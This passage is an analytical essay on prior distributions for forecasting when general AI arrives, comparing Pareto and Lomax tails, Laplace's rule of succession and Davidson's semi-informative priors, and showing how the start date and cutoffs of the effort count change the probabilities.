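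Deriving the heavy tail from a mechanism, such as a random walk, would be less circular. Suppose a field's progress goes up or down one step a year at random and must reach a certain height. The time taken to climb each step is independent of the others and follows the same heavy-tailed distribution, with α = 0.5, so the chance of a wait longer than d halves each time d quadruples. Reaching ten times the height typically takes a hundred times as long. But if the field drifts upward even slightly on average, the far tail falls exponentially. The power law therefore describes research that makes no steady progress, and it is doubtful that AI research is like that. The Lévy distribution corresponds to the walk without drift, and the inverse Gaussian to the walk with upward drift. Davidson lists both among several distributions that he had looked at only quickly and thought his own framework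 couldn't approximate.

Even if we grant the heavy tails, the argument supports a narrower range of α than it seems to. Durations can't be negative, and a stable distribution that covers only positive numbers must have α below 1. When α is between 1 and 2, the total has a finite average, and its relative spread shrinks as we add stages. At exactly α = 1 the relative spread also shrinks, but going from 10 stages to 1,000 only cuts it by a factor of two or three. The argument therefore best fits the wide uncertainty that motivates it when α is well below 1.

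The stages must also be independent, which is questionable. If one stage took longer than expected, we would probably suspect that the others would too, because we would have learned something about the difficulty of the whole field. A model with a single unknown rate of success handles this more naturally.

### A constant hazard that nobody knows

Suppose that the taxi moment has the same chance of coming each year, but that we don't know this chance, the hazard λ. If we knew λ, the probability of waiting more than t years would be e^(−λt), an exponential distribution. Since we don't, we need a prior over λ, and we average that probability over the prior.

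The gamma distribution is a convenient choice. Its density is proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ),

where α and β are both positive. The number α controls how much probability lies near zero, and β is measured in years. Averaging the exponential over this prior gives

P(D > t) = (β/(β + t))^α.

Each value of λ gives an exponential tail, but averaging over the prior gives a power-law tail. The far tail comes from small values of λ, which make long waits unsurprising and always have some probability under the prior.

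Now suppose that z years pass without success. The update multiplies the density by e^(−λz), so the new density is also a gamma, with the same α and with β + z in place of β. The probability that the total wait exceeds d is then

P(D > d, given D > z) = ((β + z)/(β + d))^α.

When β is tiny compared with z, this is the Pareto distribution (z/d)^α.

In this model, β acts like extra years of failure before the count began. A forecaster with β = 100 who has seen 57 years of failure has the same expectations about the future as one with β close to zero who has seen 157. This gives a simple way to include Davidson's objection. With α = 1 and β = 100, the chance of success in the second year of work is about 1%, compared with 50% when β is close to zero. Davidson also believed, but had not formally derived, that every Pareto distribution is the continuous limit of some distribution in his framework,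 which uses separate trials. The model settles this point. If we cut the trials into ever smaller pieces, his priors over the chance of success per trial become gamma priors over λ, and the formula above then gives a Pareto distribution for any α.

The threshold model gives the same forecasts, although failure rules out low difficulties in that model and only makes large values of λ less plausible in this one. After 57 years of failure, with α = 1 and a negligible β, the average estimate of λ is 1/57, or about 1.8% a year. The forecaster is still very unsure of λ, with 80% of the probability between about 0.2% and 4%. The true hazard stays constant in this model, but the forecaster's estimate of it falls as the failures add up.

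Setting α = 1 and letting β shrink to zero spreads the prior evenly over all values of λ, just as Laplace spread his evenly over all possible chances of success. Davidson says that the distribution Fallenstein and Mennen favoured is a Pareto distribution with α = 1, which is the continuous limit of the one that Laplace's rule produces.

The value α = 1 comes from spreading probability evenly over λ, the yearly chance of success. This choice isn't neutral, because an even spread over a related quantity gives a different α. Spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of λ gives α = 0, which produces no finite forecast without a lower limit on λ. Jaynes's argument supports that choice, since his own example was about events that happen at an unknown rate. Spreading probability evenly over the average waiting time, 1/λ, gives α = −1, which is more pessimistic still.

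One way to judge a choice of α, the tail exponent, is by how likely it makes extremely small hazards. At α = 1, the prior probability of a hazard below 1 in 10,000 a year is a tenth that of a hazard below 1 in 1,000. At α = 0.5, it is about a third. As α approaches zero, the two probabilities become almost equal, so the forecaster thinks a very hard problem may well be absurdly hard. People may find these probabilities easier to think about than a tail exponent, though it isn't obvious what evidence would settle the choice.

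The choice of a gamma distribution matters much less. The far tail depends only on the shape of the prior near λ = 0, so any prior whose density behaves like λ^(α−1) there gives the same power law. But a forecaster who is sure that the hazard is at least, say, 0.5% a year will get a tail that eventually falls exponentially. The argument also requires the hazard to be constant from year to year, which is hard to believe when the number of researchers and the amount of computation have grown so much.

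### What α = 1 implies for the taxi

If we count from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most histories treat as the beginning of AI research, 57 years had passed by 2013. With α = 1, the chance that the taxi starts is 15% within 10 years of 2013, 34% within 30 years, and 50% within 57 years (by 2070). It reaches 90% in about 2526.

These numbers depend strongly on α. At α = 0.5 the median moves to about 2184, and the chance within 30 years falls to 19%. At α = 0.155, the largest value that passes Cotton-Barratt's test for not knowing the order of magnitude, the median is around the year 7000 and the chance within 30 years is 6%. All three are Pareto distributions from the same starting point, so the arguments from dimensional analysis and stable distributions give no reason to prefer one over the others.

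They are also forecasts of when the taxi starts, which is easy to forget. Cotton-Barratt described the work as a model of how difficult it is to build a general-purpose AI. One part of Davidson's report describes it as a distribution over the total time until general AI, although he notes the different target elsewhere. If the taxi takes ten years, the forecaster who gives it a 34% chance of starting within 30 years should give general AI only a 26% chance of arriving in that time. The chance of general AI in the first ten years would be zero rather than 15%.

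Counting from 2013, the same calculation gives a 19% chance that the taxi would start by 2026. If it has started, we should replace the prior with a forecast based on what we now know. If it hasn't, the median moves to 2096, because 70 years have passed without it starting.

### More weight on early dates

Fallenstein and Mennen concluded, according to MIRI, that a Pareto distribution calls for a "much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a less skewed distribution with the same median, such as a normal. The table compares the Pareto forecast with a normal distribution for the remaining wait in 2013, with a median of 57 years and a standard deviation of 20. (I.e. the normal is centred on 2070, and the tiny part of it that falls before 2013 is removed.)

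| Years after 2013 | Chance of the taxi by then: Pareto / normal | Chance in the following year, if still waiting: Pareto / normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% / 0% | 1.7% / 0.04% |
| 10 | 15% / 0.7% | 1.5% / 0.1% |
| 30 | 34% / 9% | 1.1% / 0.9% |
| 57 | 50% / 50% | 0.9% / 4% |
| 100 | 64% / 98% | 0.6% / 12% |
| 200 | 78% / nearly 100% | 0.4% / 31% |

A forecaster using the Pareto distribution thinks the taxi is about twenty times as likely to start within the first ten years as a forecaster using the normal distribution does. Only the forecaster using the normal distribution could reasonably ignore those years.

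The standard deviation of 20 years is made up, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The hazard of a normal distribution always rises over time, while the hazard of a Pareto distribution always falls. If the two have the same median, their hazards add up to the same total by that date (the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69). The Pareto hazard accumulates more of this total early on, so the Pareto forecaster gives a higher chance of success by any date before the median. Even the most spread-out normal we could use here, cut off at 2013 and with a median of 2070, would give less than an 11.5% chance of success in the first ten years.

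The same reasoning shows that the Pareto forecaster gives a lower chance of success by any date after the median than the normal forecaster does. In the table, that forecaster leaves a 22% chance that the taxi hasn't started 200 years after 2013, which the normal forecaster considers practically impossible. The Pareto distribution puts more probability on both early and late dates and less on the middle, with only 32% between 20 and 80 years ahead, compared with about 84% for the normal. So it could also be used to argue for very long-term strategies. Arguing for a short-term focus takes a further premise, such as that preparation is urgent if the taxi will start soon, while there will be time to prepare later if it won't. The choice of target weakens the urgency a little, because an early taxi would give early warning but wouldn't mean that general AI itself arrives early.

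The normal distribution is also a poor alternative. Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with the point that it makes a forecaster more and more confident of success in the next year as failure continues, which the last column of the table shows. He argues that after 500 years of sustained effort without general AI, we shouldn't become surer each year that the next one will bring success. He thinks a log-normal distribution, which is normal on a logarithmic axis, could be reasonable for researcher-years or computation if we had some end-point by which to expect success.

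Suppose instead that the remaining wait follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 57 years, and that one standard deviation is a factor of ten in either direction. The chance that the taxi starts within ten years is then 22%, which is more than the Pareto gives. If one standard deviation is only a factor of e, about 2.7, the chance is 4%. Much of the early probability therefore comes from uncertainty over several orders of magnitude, and the Pareto is one of several ways to express that uncertainty. A forecaster who rejects all three justifications for the Pareto but has no idea of the scale should still take early dates seriously.

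### Has any set of solved problems followed a Pareto distribution?

One reader of Cotton-Barratt's essay on problems of unknown difficulty wasn't convinced by its choice of the Pareto distribution, and asked why we should expect the difficulty of problems to follow it and whether the difficulty of any set of solved problems had done so. Cotton-Barratt replied that Fallenstein and Mennen gave more thorough justifications, and that he hadn't really been defending the distribution, so he had perhaps passed over it too quickly.

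Dimensional analysis, stable distributions and an unknown hazard are all reasons for giving a certain state of ignorance a certain mathematical form. They don't answer the question about solved problems, because none of them is a record of how long those problems took.

A defender could say that no such record is necessary, because the distribution describes what a forecaster knows about one problem and not how difficulty varies across many. This has some merit, since we can reasonably give a coin of unknown bias a 50% chance of landing heads without claiming that half of all such coins do. But it supports the general form of the distribution better than it supports a specific α. Cotton-Barratt thought it was hard to see how to derive α from first principles, and hoped to estimate it from a very broad class of problems that people had solved in the past.

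A forecaster who uses α = 1 for every problem they know nothing about is predicting that, of the problems that have been open for 50 years, people will solve about half within the next 50 years and about three-quarters within the next 150. If people solve far fewer, α = 1 is too optimistic for problems of that kind, even if it looked like a natural starting point.

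## How does a record of failure change the prior?

The value α = 1 comes from the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and spread his prior evenly over all chances from 0 to 1. After N successes in a row, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2). For about 5,000 years of sunrises, the rule gives a 1 in 1,826,215 chance that the sun won't rise tomorrow, according to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011).

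Under the same rule, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures in a row is 1/(n + 2).

In his 2021 report, Davidson applied Laplace's rule to general AI, which by his definition must also cost no more than a human doing the same work. He counted one trial a year from 1956, which made 64 failures by 2020. The chance of 16 more failures, through 2036, is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of general AI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

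### What the rule implies about 1956

Davidson rejected the 20% because the same rule makes early success too likely. Under that rule, the scientists at the Dartmouth workshop should have expected a 50% chance of general AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. Lowering the first-year chance to correct this optimism also lowers the forecast for 2036.

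The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, even when the research is the same. With two-year trials, there are five in the first decade, and the chance of success falls from 91% to 83%. With one-month trials, there are 120, and the chance rises to 99%.

The forecast for 2036 hardly changes, however. One-month trials give 20%, just as one-year trials do. (The figures in this section that no source is named for are illustrative calculations.) If each trial lasts τ years, Laplace's rule gives

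P(D > t) = τ/(τ + t),

so there is always an even chance of success within the first trial, whether that is a month or two years. After 64 years, τ is too small to matter and the distribution is almost exactly a Pareto with α = 1. In the early years τ matters a great deal. Laplace's rule therefore does contain a time scale, and a forecaster sets it by choosing a trial, perhaps without noticing.

An even spread is also only one way to express ignorance about a chance. Another is the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on chances close to 0 and 1. *Laplace's rule of succession in information geometry* (2015) describes Laplace's rule as adding one to the count of each outcome and the Jeffreys prior as adding one half. After 64 failures, the Jeffreys prior gives a chance of 1/130 for the next year and 11% by 2036, compared with 1/66 and 20% under Laplace's rule. *Induction and the rule of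 succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) raises the question of why two priors meant to express ignorance should give different answers from the same data. The Jeffreys prior still has the problem of high early chances, since it gives 50% for the first year and 82% for the first ten.

### Two numbers to choose

Davidson's repair keeps the imaginary observations, which he calls virtual successes and virtual failures, but lets the forecaster choose how many there are. The forecaster sets two numbers:

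- The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. It expresses how hard the problem looked before anyone tried.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that first opinion.

If v virtual successes make up a fraction 1/N of the virtual observations, there are vN virtual observations in total. After n real failures there are still v successes, but vN + n observations. The chance that the next trial succeeds is therefore

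v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1, and the Jeffreys prior is N = 2 and v = 0.5. Each failure adds 1/v to the denominator, so failures lower the chance of success faster for a forecaster with fewer virtual successes. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of someone who starts with a chance of 1/100. After 100 failures, the chance is 1/200 if v = 1 and 1/110 if v = 10.

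A forecaster can also remove the dependence on trial length by choosing N so that the chance of success in the first 20 years is, say, 10%. Monthly trials then get a smaller first-trial probability than yearly ones, which offsets their greater number.

### The shifted Pareto distribution

Now let the trials become very short, so that effort is continuous and t is the number of years spent so far. The hazard at time t is v/(vN + t). To find the chance of no success by time d, we add up the hazard from 0 to d, which gives v × ln((vN + d)/vN), and raise e to minus that total:

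P(D > d) = (vN/(vN + d))^v.

A gamma prior over an unknown constant hazard led to the same formula, with β in place of vN and α in place of v, so z years of failure again turn vN into vN + z. The formula describes a Pareto distribution shifted by vN years, with tail exponent v, also called the Lomax distribution. Davidson listed the Lomax among the forms he thought his framework couldn't approximate, but his framework turns into exactly that distribution when the trials are short. This mistake doesn't affect his results.

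The arguments from ignorance did not determine α or allow a minimum scale. A forecaster can set both by estimating how likely success was in the first year and how much a given run of failures should lower that chance.

The shift also determines how long a record of failure must be before it lowers the hazard much. The hazard stays close to 1/N while z is much smaller than vN, then approaches the scale-free pattern v/z once z is much larger. With N = 300 and v = 1, the change comes at around 300 years, so the 64 years of failure up to 2020 lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Under Laplace's rule, the same 64 years lower it from 1/2 to 1/66.

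A forecaster using Laplace's rule updates much more than one with N = 300 and v = 1 because the failures were much more surprising under Laplace's rule. The Laplace forecaster would have given a 1.5% chance of 64 failures in a row, while the other would have given 82%.

### How hard should it have looked at the start?

To choose N, Davidson looked at reference classes, or groups of similar past cases. He thought the most informative was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Such a list leaves out failed projects, which he tried to allow for in his conservative estimate of the first-trial probability. That estimate was 1/300, which gives a 25% chance of success within 100 years. His optimistic estimate was 1/50, which gives a 50% chance within 50 years. He found it hard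 to justify anything below 1/3,000.

Two other classes gave upper limits. He reasoned that if scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and we expect fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years, then the first-trial probability for each should be below 1/100. He also supposed that history contains two developments that transformed work and society as much as general AI might, and concluded that the probability should be below 1/130. A fourth class, mathematical conjectures, suggested about 1/170, but he considered it the least relevant.

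He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He thought all of these arguments were fairly weak, and that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI considered the choice of reference classes one of the most important parts of the framework because it greatly affects the conclusions.

N is supposed to describe what a sensible person would have believed in 1956, but a forecaster choosing it now knows that general AI didn't arrive in the following decades. If that knowledge leads them to choose a larger N, and they then update on the same decades of failure, they count the failure twice.

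### How much should each failure count?

Davidson favoured values of v between 0.5 and 1, mainly because the resulting updates seemed reasonable to him. The table shows his figures for a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100, and then the chance of general AI by 2036 for three values of N, counting yearly trials from 1956.

| Virtual successes (v) | Yearly chance after 50 failures, from 1/100 | Yearly chance after 100 failures, from 1/100 | By 2036, N = 100 | By 2036, N = 300 | By 2036, N = 1,000 |
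|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 | 11% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 | 14% | 5.1% | 1.6% |

He thought v = 0.1 gives much too large an update. If the yearly chance is 1/100, 50 years of failure isn't very surprising and shouldn't cut the chance to 1/600. He also thought v = 10 gives too small an update, because 100 years of failure would be somewhat surprising (about a 37% chance) and should lower the estimate below 1/110.

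He had two lesser reasons. He thought the true yearly chance is more likely to lie between 0 and 1/10,000 than between 1/10,000 and 2/10,000, which requires v to be at most 1. Setting v = 1 also makes N easy to interpret, because the chance of success within the first N − 1 trials is then 50%.

Within his preferred range, v affects the forecast to 2036 much less than N does. The table overstates even this effect, because a forecaster who lowers v would probably also lower N to keep the same chance of success in the first century. For example, N = 100 and v = 1 give a 50% chance in the first 100 years, and keeping that chance with v = 0.5 requires an N of about 50. The chance by 2036 then falls from 8.9% to 8.0%, rather than to the 6.4% that results from leaving N at 100.

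The choice of v matters more over longer periods. With N = 100, moving from v = 1 to v = 0.5 lowers the chance of general AI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. With N = 300, the same change raises the chance that general AI takes more than 10,000 years of effort from 3% to 12%.

These values of v also describe someone who knows more about the scale than Cotton-Barratt's test allows, since the test limits any factor of ten to 30% of the prior probability. With v = 1 and N = 300, the range from about 95 to 950 years holds 52%. With v = 0.5, the most probable factor of ten still holds 41%. To pass the test, v must be about 0.25 or less, which gives a 2.7% probability of general AI by 2036 according to Davidson's table. Davidson thought such a heavy tail made the forecaster give up too easily, but someone who has no idea of the scale should be quick to give up on a first guess. The disagreement is over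 how much people knew about general AI before they started, and Davidson's reference classes are weak evidence on that.

### The forecasts of 2021

With yearly trials, N = 300 and v = 1, the chance of general AI by 2036 was 4%. Counting researchers or computation instead of years gave higher figures, because both were growing quickly. Davidson weighted the three counts equally and set aside 10% for the possibility that general AI is impossible. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Using low values for all the inputs gave 1% for 2036, and using high values gave 18%.

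When a forecaster mixes several priors, failure changes the weights on the priors as well as each prior. Suppose someone gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After 64 failures, the weights become about 7%, 36% and 56%, because that many failures was unlikely under the most optimistic prior. The chance of general AI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

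The same update can make an optimist end up more pessimistic than a moderate. Suppose two forecasters both start with a 20% probability that general AI is impossible. For the case where it is possible, one uses a first-trial probability of 1/50 and the other uses 1/10. After 64 failures, the first puts the probability of impossibility at 37% and the chance of general AI by 2036 at 7.9%, while the second puts them at 67% and 5.9%. Davidson took updates this large as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

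He offered the 8% as a starting point for readers to adjust based on how AI research was going. For example, someone who could see in 2020 that general AI wouldn't arrive before the end of 2025 should lower it to 4.6%. He also thought that anyone who trusted surveys of AI researchers should raise it, because the researchers gave higher probabilities for the coming decades. He planned a separate report on whether economic trends justified raising or lowering it.

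In the simplest case, if nobody has built general AI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years. With N = 300 and v = 1, the chance of success is then 1/370 in the following year and about 2.6% over the next ten years. The ten-year chance was 2.7% at the end of 2020, so six more years of failure barely change it. From the end of 2026, the ten-year chance is 5.6% with N = 100, 0.9% with N = 1,000, and 12% under Laplace's rule. These figures ignore what AI systems learned to do in those six years.

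A record of failure is a better argument against high forecasts than for very low ones. With N = 1,000 and v = 1, Davidson's forecast gives a 1.5% chance of general AI by 2036. If the forecaster ignored the 64 failures and kept a constant yearly chance of 1/1,000, it would be 1.6%. Someone who thinks general AI has almost no chance of arriving soon must have believed from the outset that it would take many centuries, or must rely on other evidence, such as how far current systems seem to be from the goal.

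### Does the form of the distribution matter?

In an appendix, Davidson argued that his estimate depends mainly on his inputs, not on the form of the distribution. He thought that once we fix how hard the problem looked at first and how to update on failure, any reasonable smooth distribution would give a chance of general AI by 2036 within a factor of two of his.

His checks support this. With N = 300 and v = 1, the probability of general AI by 2036 is 4.2%. A constant yearly chance, which isn't updated after failures, gives 5.2%, and a prior that spreads probability evenly across years gives 5.3%. He also tried a model in which general AI requires several independent achievements. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held at about 25%, two achievements give 5.4% and a hundred give 6.9%.

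A log-uniform distribution over years of effort is a harder test. If it runs from 1 to 100 million years, the chance of success within 100 years is again 25%, but the chance between 2020 and 2036 is only 1.6%, well outside the factor of two. If it runs from 10 to 100,000 years, the chance of success within 100 years is still 25%, and the chance between 2020 and 2036 is 3.0%, which is within the factor of two.

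Davidson could reply that the first of these is unreasonable because it puts 12.5% on success in the first ten years, compared with about 3% in his own prior. That seems right, but then his claim covers only priors that already match his for both the early years and the first century. A forecaster who doesn't know the scale may not agree with him about either.

He also made an exception for the belief that general AI will almost certainly have arrived by some end-point. He recommended a log-uniform distribution in such cases, because his framework's tail is too long to express that belief. For example, suppose that general AI needs at least 10^20 arithmetic operations, and that someone is 90% sure it needs no more than 10^40. If each factor of ten is a trial and v = 1, the framework puts more than half of the probability in the first three factors of ten. So the choice of distribution matters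 when it adds a belief about the upper end.

### Objections to treating research as a series of trials

In his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed his report, Davidson discussed at length the objection that research isn't a series of independent trials with the same chance of success. General AI will require many steps that build on each other, so it was far less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, but his model makes the first year the most likely of all.

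He gave three replies. We could start the count later, for example in 1966, though he granted that the real chance would rise gradually rather than jump in one year. We could use the model with several achievements, which makes early success unlikely and gives similar answers after a few decades. Or we could drop the trials and treat the result as a distribution over the total effort required.

The third reply is the most general, since a forecast needs only that distribution. He acknowledged that without the trials, there is no particular reason to choose this family of distributions over another. The case for it then depends on the argument that the form doesn't matter much.

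The second reply depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. The model assumes only that at least one is missing, and that one could be the last. If we knew that three independent achievements were still missing, and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance of general AI by 2036 would drop from 20% to 0.8%. Davidson kept this result to an appendix because assuming that several achievements were still missing in 2020 requires a controversial judgement about the state of AI research, which his report was meant to avoid. He also called the assumption of independence aggressive. Even if people had completed 997 of 1,000 achievements, the model would still treat the last three as hard, because the earlier successes would not affect its estimate of their difficulty.

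Another objection is that the method could give a real chance to absurd events, such as finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson answered that the inputs would be different, because no serious scientific field is looking for the stone, people searched for it for centuries, and we should put far more weight on its being impossible. This answers the objection, but it also shows how heavily the result depends on the inputs. Reviewers suggested other reference classes for general AI, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Anyone who found those more fitting than his 11 successful technologies would choose a much larger N, and we could not use the mathematics to show that they were wrong.

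The inputs may also depend too little on the goal being forecast. The same procedure should give different forecasts for a chess grandmaster program, general AI and superintelligence. Davidson thought it could, because people would pick different reference classes for each, but he was less confident that it would reflect small changes in the definition. For example, general AI becomes easier to build if we drop his condition that it must cost no more than a human, but few people would have a precise enough sense of N to say whether N should fall from 300 to 250.

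## Where should the count of effort begin, and where should the range end?

Davidson mostly counted effort from 1956 and usually set no date by which general AI had to arrive. A forecaster who makes these choices differently can get a very different answer from the same distribution. Three limits are easy to confuse here. The start of the count is the date or event at which effort is zero. The lower cutoff is the smallest effort, measured from that start, at which success has any chance. The upper cutoff is the effort by which success is certain, if the problem can be solved at all. For example, a forecaster might count from 1956 and think that general AI needed at least ten years and that 1,000 years would certainly be enough. The three limits then fall in 1956, 1966 and 2956.

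### Why the lower cutoff cancels

Suppose that the prior is a Pareto distribution with a lower cutoff of m, so that P(D > d) = (m/d)^α for any d above m. People then spend z units of effort without success, where z is more than m. To get the posterior, we divide the chance that D exceeds d by the chance that it exceeds z:

(m/d)^α / (m/z)^α = (z/d)^α.

The cutoff m appears in both terms and cancels. The same happens with a log-uniform distribution between m and an upper cutoff y:

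[ln(y/d) / ln(y/m)] / [ln(y/z) / ln(y/m)] = ln(y/d) / ln(y/z).

If one forecaster had set the minimum at one year and another at ten years, they would have disagreed in 1960 about the next few years. Since 1966, their forecasts would have been the same if they used the same α and the same start.

The lower cutoff still matters if effort hasn't reached it yet. Someone who is sure that general AI needs at least 100 years of work from 1956 gives it no chance before 2056 and, with α = 1, an even chance by 2156. The cutoff also affects how surprising it is that nobody has built general AI yet, which matters to anyone who thinks it may be impossible.

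### Why the start of the count doesn't cancel

A change of unit multiplies z and d by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But if we start the count s years earlier, we add s to both numbers, and the chance that the wait goes on from z to d becomes

((z + s)/(d + s))^α,

which is a different number from (z/d)^α. Scale invariance protects a forecast against a change of unit, but it doesn't protect it against a change of zero.

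Suppose that nobody has built general AI by the end of 2026. The table shows what follows from three possible starts. (Figures in this section that have no named source are illustrative calculations.)

| Start of the count | Years without success | Chance in the next ten years, α = 1 | Chance in the next ten years, α = 0.5 | Median date, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 83 | 10.8% | 5.5% | 2109 |
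| 1956 | 70 | 12.5% | 6.5% | 2096 |
| 2012 | 14 | 42% | 24% | 2040 |

Moving the start from 1956 to 1943 hardly changes the chance of general AI in the next decade, because it adds only 13 years to 70. Moving the start to 2012 more than triples that chance. The estimates counting from 1956 and 2012 converge slowly as failure continues. If there were still no general AI at the end of 2100, the chance for the following ten years would be 6.5% counting from 1956 and 10% counting from 2012.

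### What could justify 1943, 1956 or 2012?

A forecaster could start counting effort at any of several dates, but needs a reason for ignoring the years before the one chosen. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a network of nerve cells, a forerunner of today's neural networks. The 1956 Dartmouth workshop gave the field of artificial intelligence its name and its goal. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field then switched to that approach.

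Davidson's test for a start date is that failure before it should tell us very little about the chance of success after it. A start in 1956 passes fairly easily, since hardly anyone had tried to build general AI before then. A start in 2012 is harder to defend, because many people had been trying for more than half a century. To ignore their failure, we must believe that they couldn't have succeeded, however easy or hard the remaining work is.

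Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a problem with a routine part. Effort spent on that part gives no information about how hard the rest is, so the count should begin when the routine part is done. Someone who counts from 2012 could argue that building fast enough computers was such a part. Davidson considers starting in 2000 for this reason. Around then, $1 billion could first buy machines that perform 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, a median estimate of what matching the human brain would take.

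This reasoning is plausible, but it relies on a view about what general AI requires, which a prior based on ignorance was supposed to avoid. It also makes it easy to choose the start date with hindsight. We single out 2012 because the work that followed went well, and we would probably have forgotten the contest if it hadn't. Anyone who restarts the count whenever researchers adopt a new method will also always be optimistic, because with α = 1, a count that began less than ten years ago gives a better than even chance of success in the next ten years.

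A late start combined with a pure Pareto distribution also fails a simple check. At the end of 2013, a forecaster who counted from 2012 with α = 1 would have given general AI a 91% chance of arriving by the end of 2023. Nobody should have believed that in 2013, and the method looks more reasonable in 2026 only because 13 more years have passed. Davidson replaced Laplace's rule because of the same problem, so a late start needs the same fix.

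Giving some weight to each start doesn't settle the matter either, because the weights have to change as failures accumulate. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1956 and 2012, and uses α = 1 and the same lower cutoff for both. By the end of 2026, the record of failure is five times as likely under the 2012 start, which allows only 14 years for success instead of 70. The weights become 1/6 and 5/6, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 37%, compared with 27% if the weights had stayed equal. Failure shifts weight toward the later start, which gives the more hopeful forecast, because under that start the failures before 2012 were certain.

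### How much the start matters once early success is unlikely

Davidson's first-trial probability, 1/N, limits the chance of success at the very beginning. With one virtual success, the chance of general AI between 2020 and 2036 is approximately

16 / (N + years counted up to 2020 + 16).

The years before 2020 are added to N, so starting the count earlier has the same effect as believing the problem looked harder at the outset. The choice of start therefore matters only if it adds or removes many years compared with N, as his table of the chance of general AI by 2036 shows.

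| Start of the count | First-trial probability 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Davidson took 1945 as the date of the first digital computer, and 1650 as roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. With a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, the forecast is the same for any start from 1945 to 2000. With a probability of 1/50, the forecast is 19% for a start in 2000 and under 4% for a start in 1650. With Laplace's rule, which sets the first-trial probability at 1/2, he found that moving the start from 1800 to 2000 raises the forecast from 7% to 43%.

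With N = 300 and one virtual success, the repair lowers the chance of general AI in the ten years after 2026 from 42% to 3.1% when effort is counted from 2012. Counting from 1956 gives 2.6%. The 42% in the earlier table came from combining a late start with no expectation that the problem would be hard.

### Counting from the beginning of civilisation

The table has a 5000 BC row to address the objection that the search for general AI may be 7,000 years old, because people have tried to automate parts of their work since society began and general AI would automate all of it. If every one of those years counted fully, the chance of general AI by 2036 would be about 0.2% whatever the first-trial probability.

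Davidson thought this misleading, because technology advances much faster now than in ancient times, and a year in 3000 BC was worth far less as an attempt. He therefore weighted each year by world population, by the percentage growth of the world economy, or by the percentage growth of French GDP per person, which he used as a measure of technological progress at the frontier. He chose France partly because it has usable data and was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. He set the average weight of the years from 1956 to 2020 at 1. On this scale, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to the following number of modern years.

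| Weighting | Modern years before 1956 | By 2036, first-trial probability 1/2 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| No weight before 1956 | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

All three weightings reduce seven thousand years to the equivalent of less than 250 modern years. This agreement is reassuring because the measures he considered most relevant have the least certain ancient data. He concluded that very early starts are a reason to avoid the top of his range of forecasts, but can't justify a forecast much below 1%. Under the same weights, 139 to 220 modern years are added to the 70 since 1956, and a pure Pareto distribution with α = 1 gives a 3.3% to 4.6% chance of general AI in the ten years after 2026.

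Even if we weight effort by technological progress, we still assume that ancient farmers and blacksmiths were working on general AI to a small degree. Few of their failures are evidence of how hard it is to make a machine think, so the weighted figures are best read as a lower limit on the forecasts that the length of the search can justify.

### What an upper cutoff does to the forecast

Cotton-Barratt's prior runs from a low difficulty x to a high difficulty y. Once people have put in x effort without success, x cancels out of the forecast, which still depends on y. The table assumes that effort is counted from 1956 and that no one succeeds by the end of 2026.

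| Upper cutoff, in years from 1956 | Chance of general AI in the next ten years |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% |

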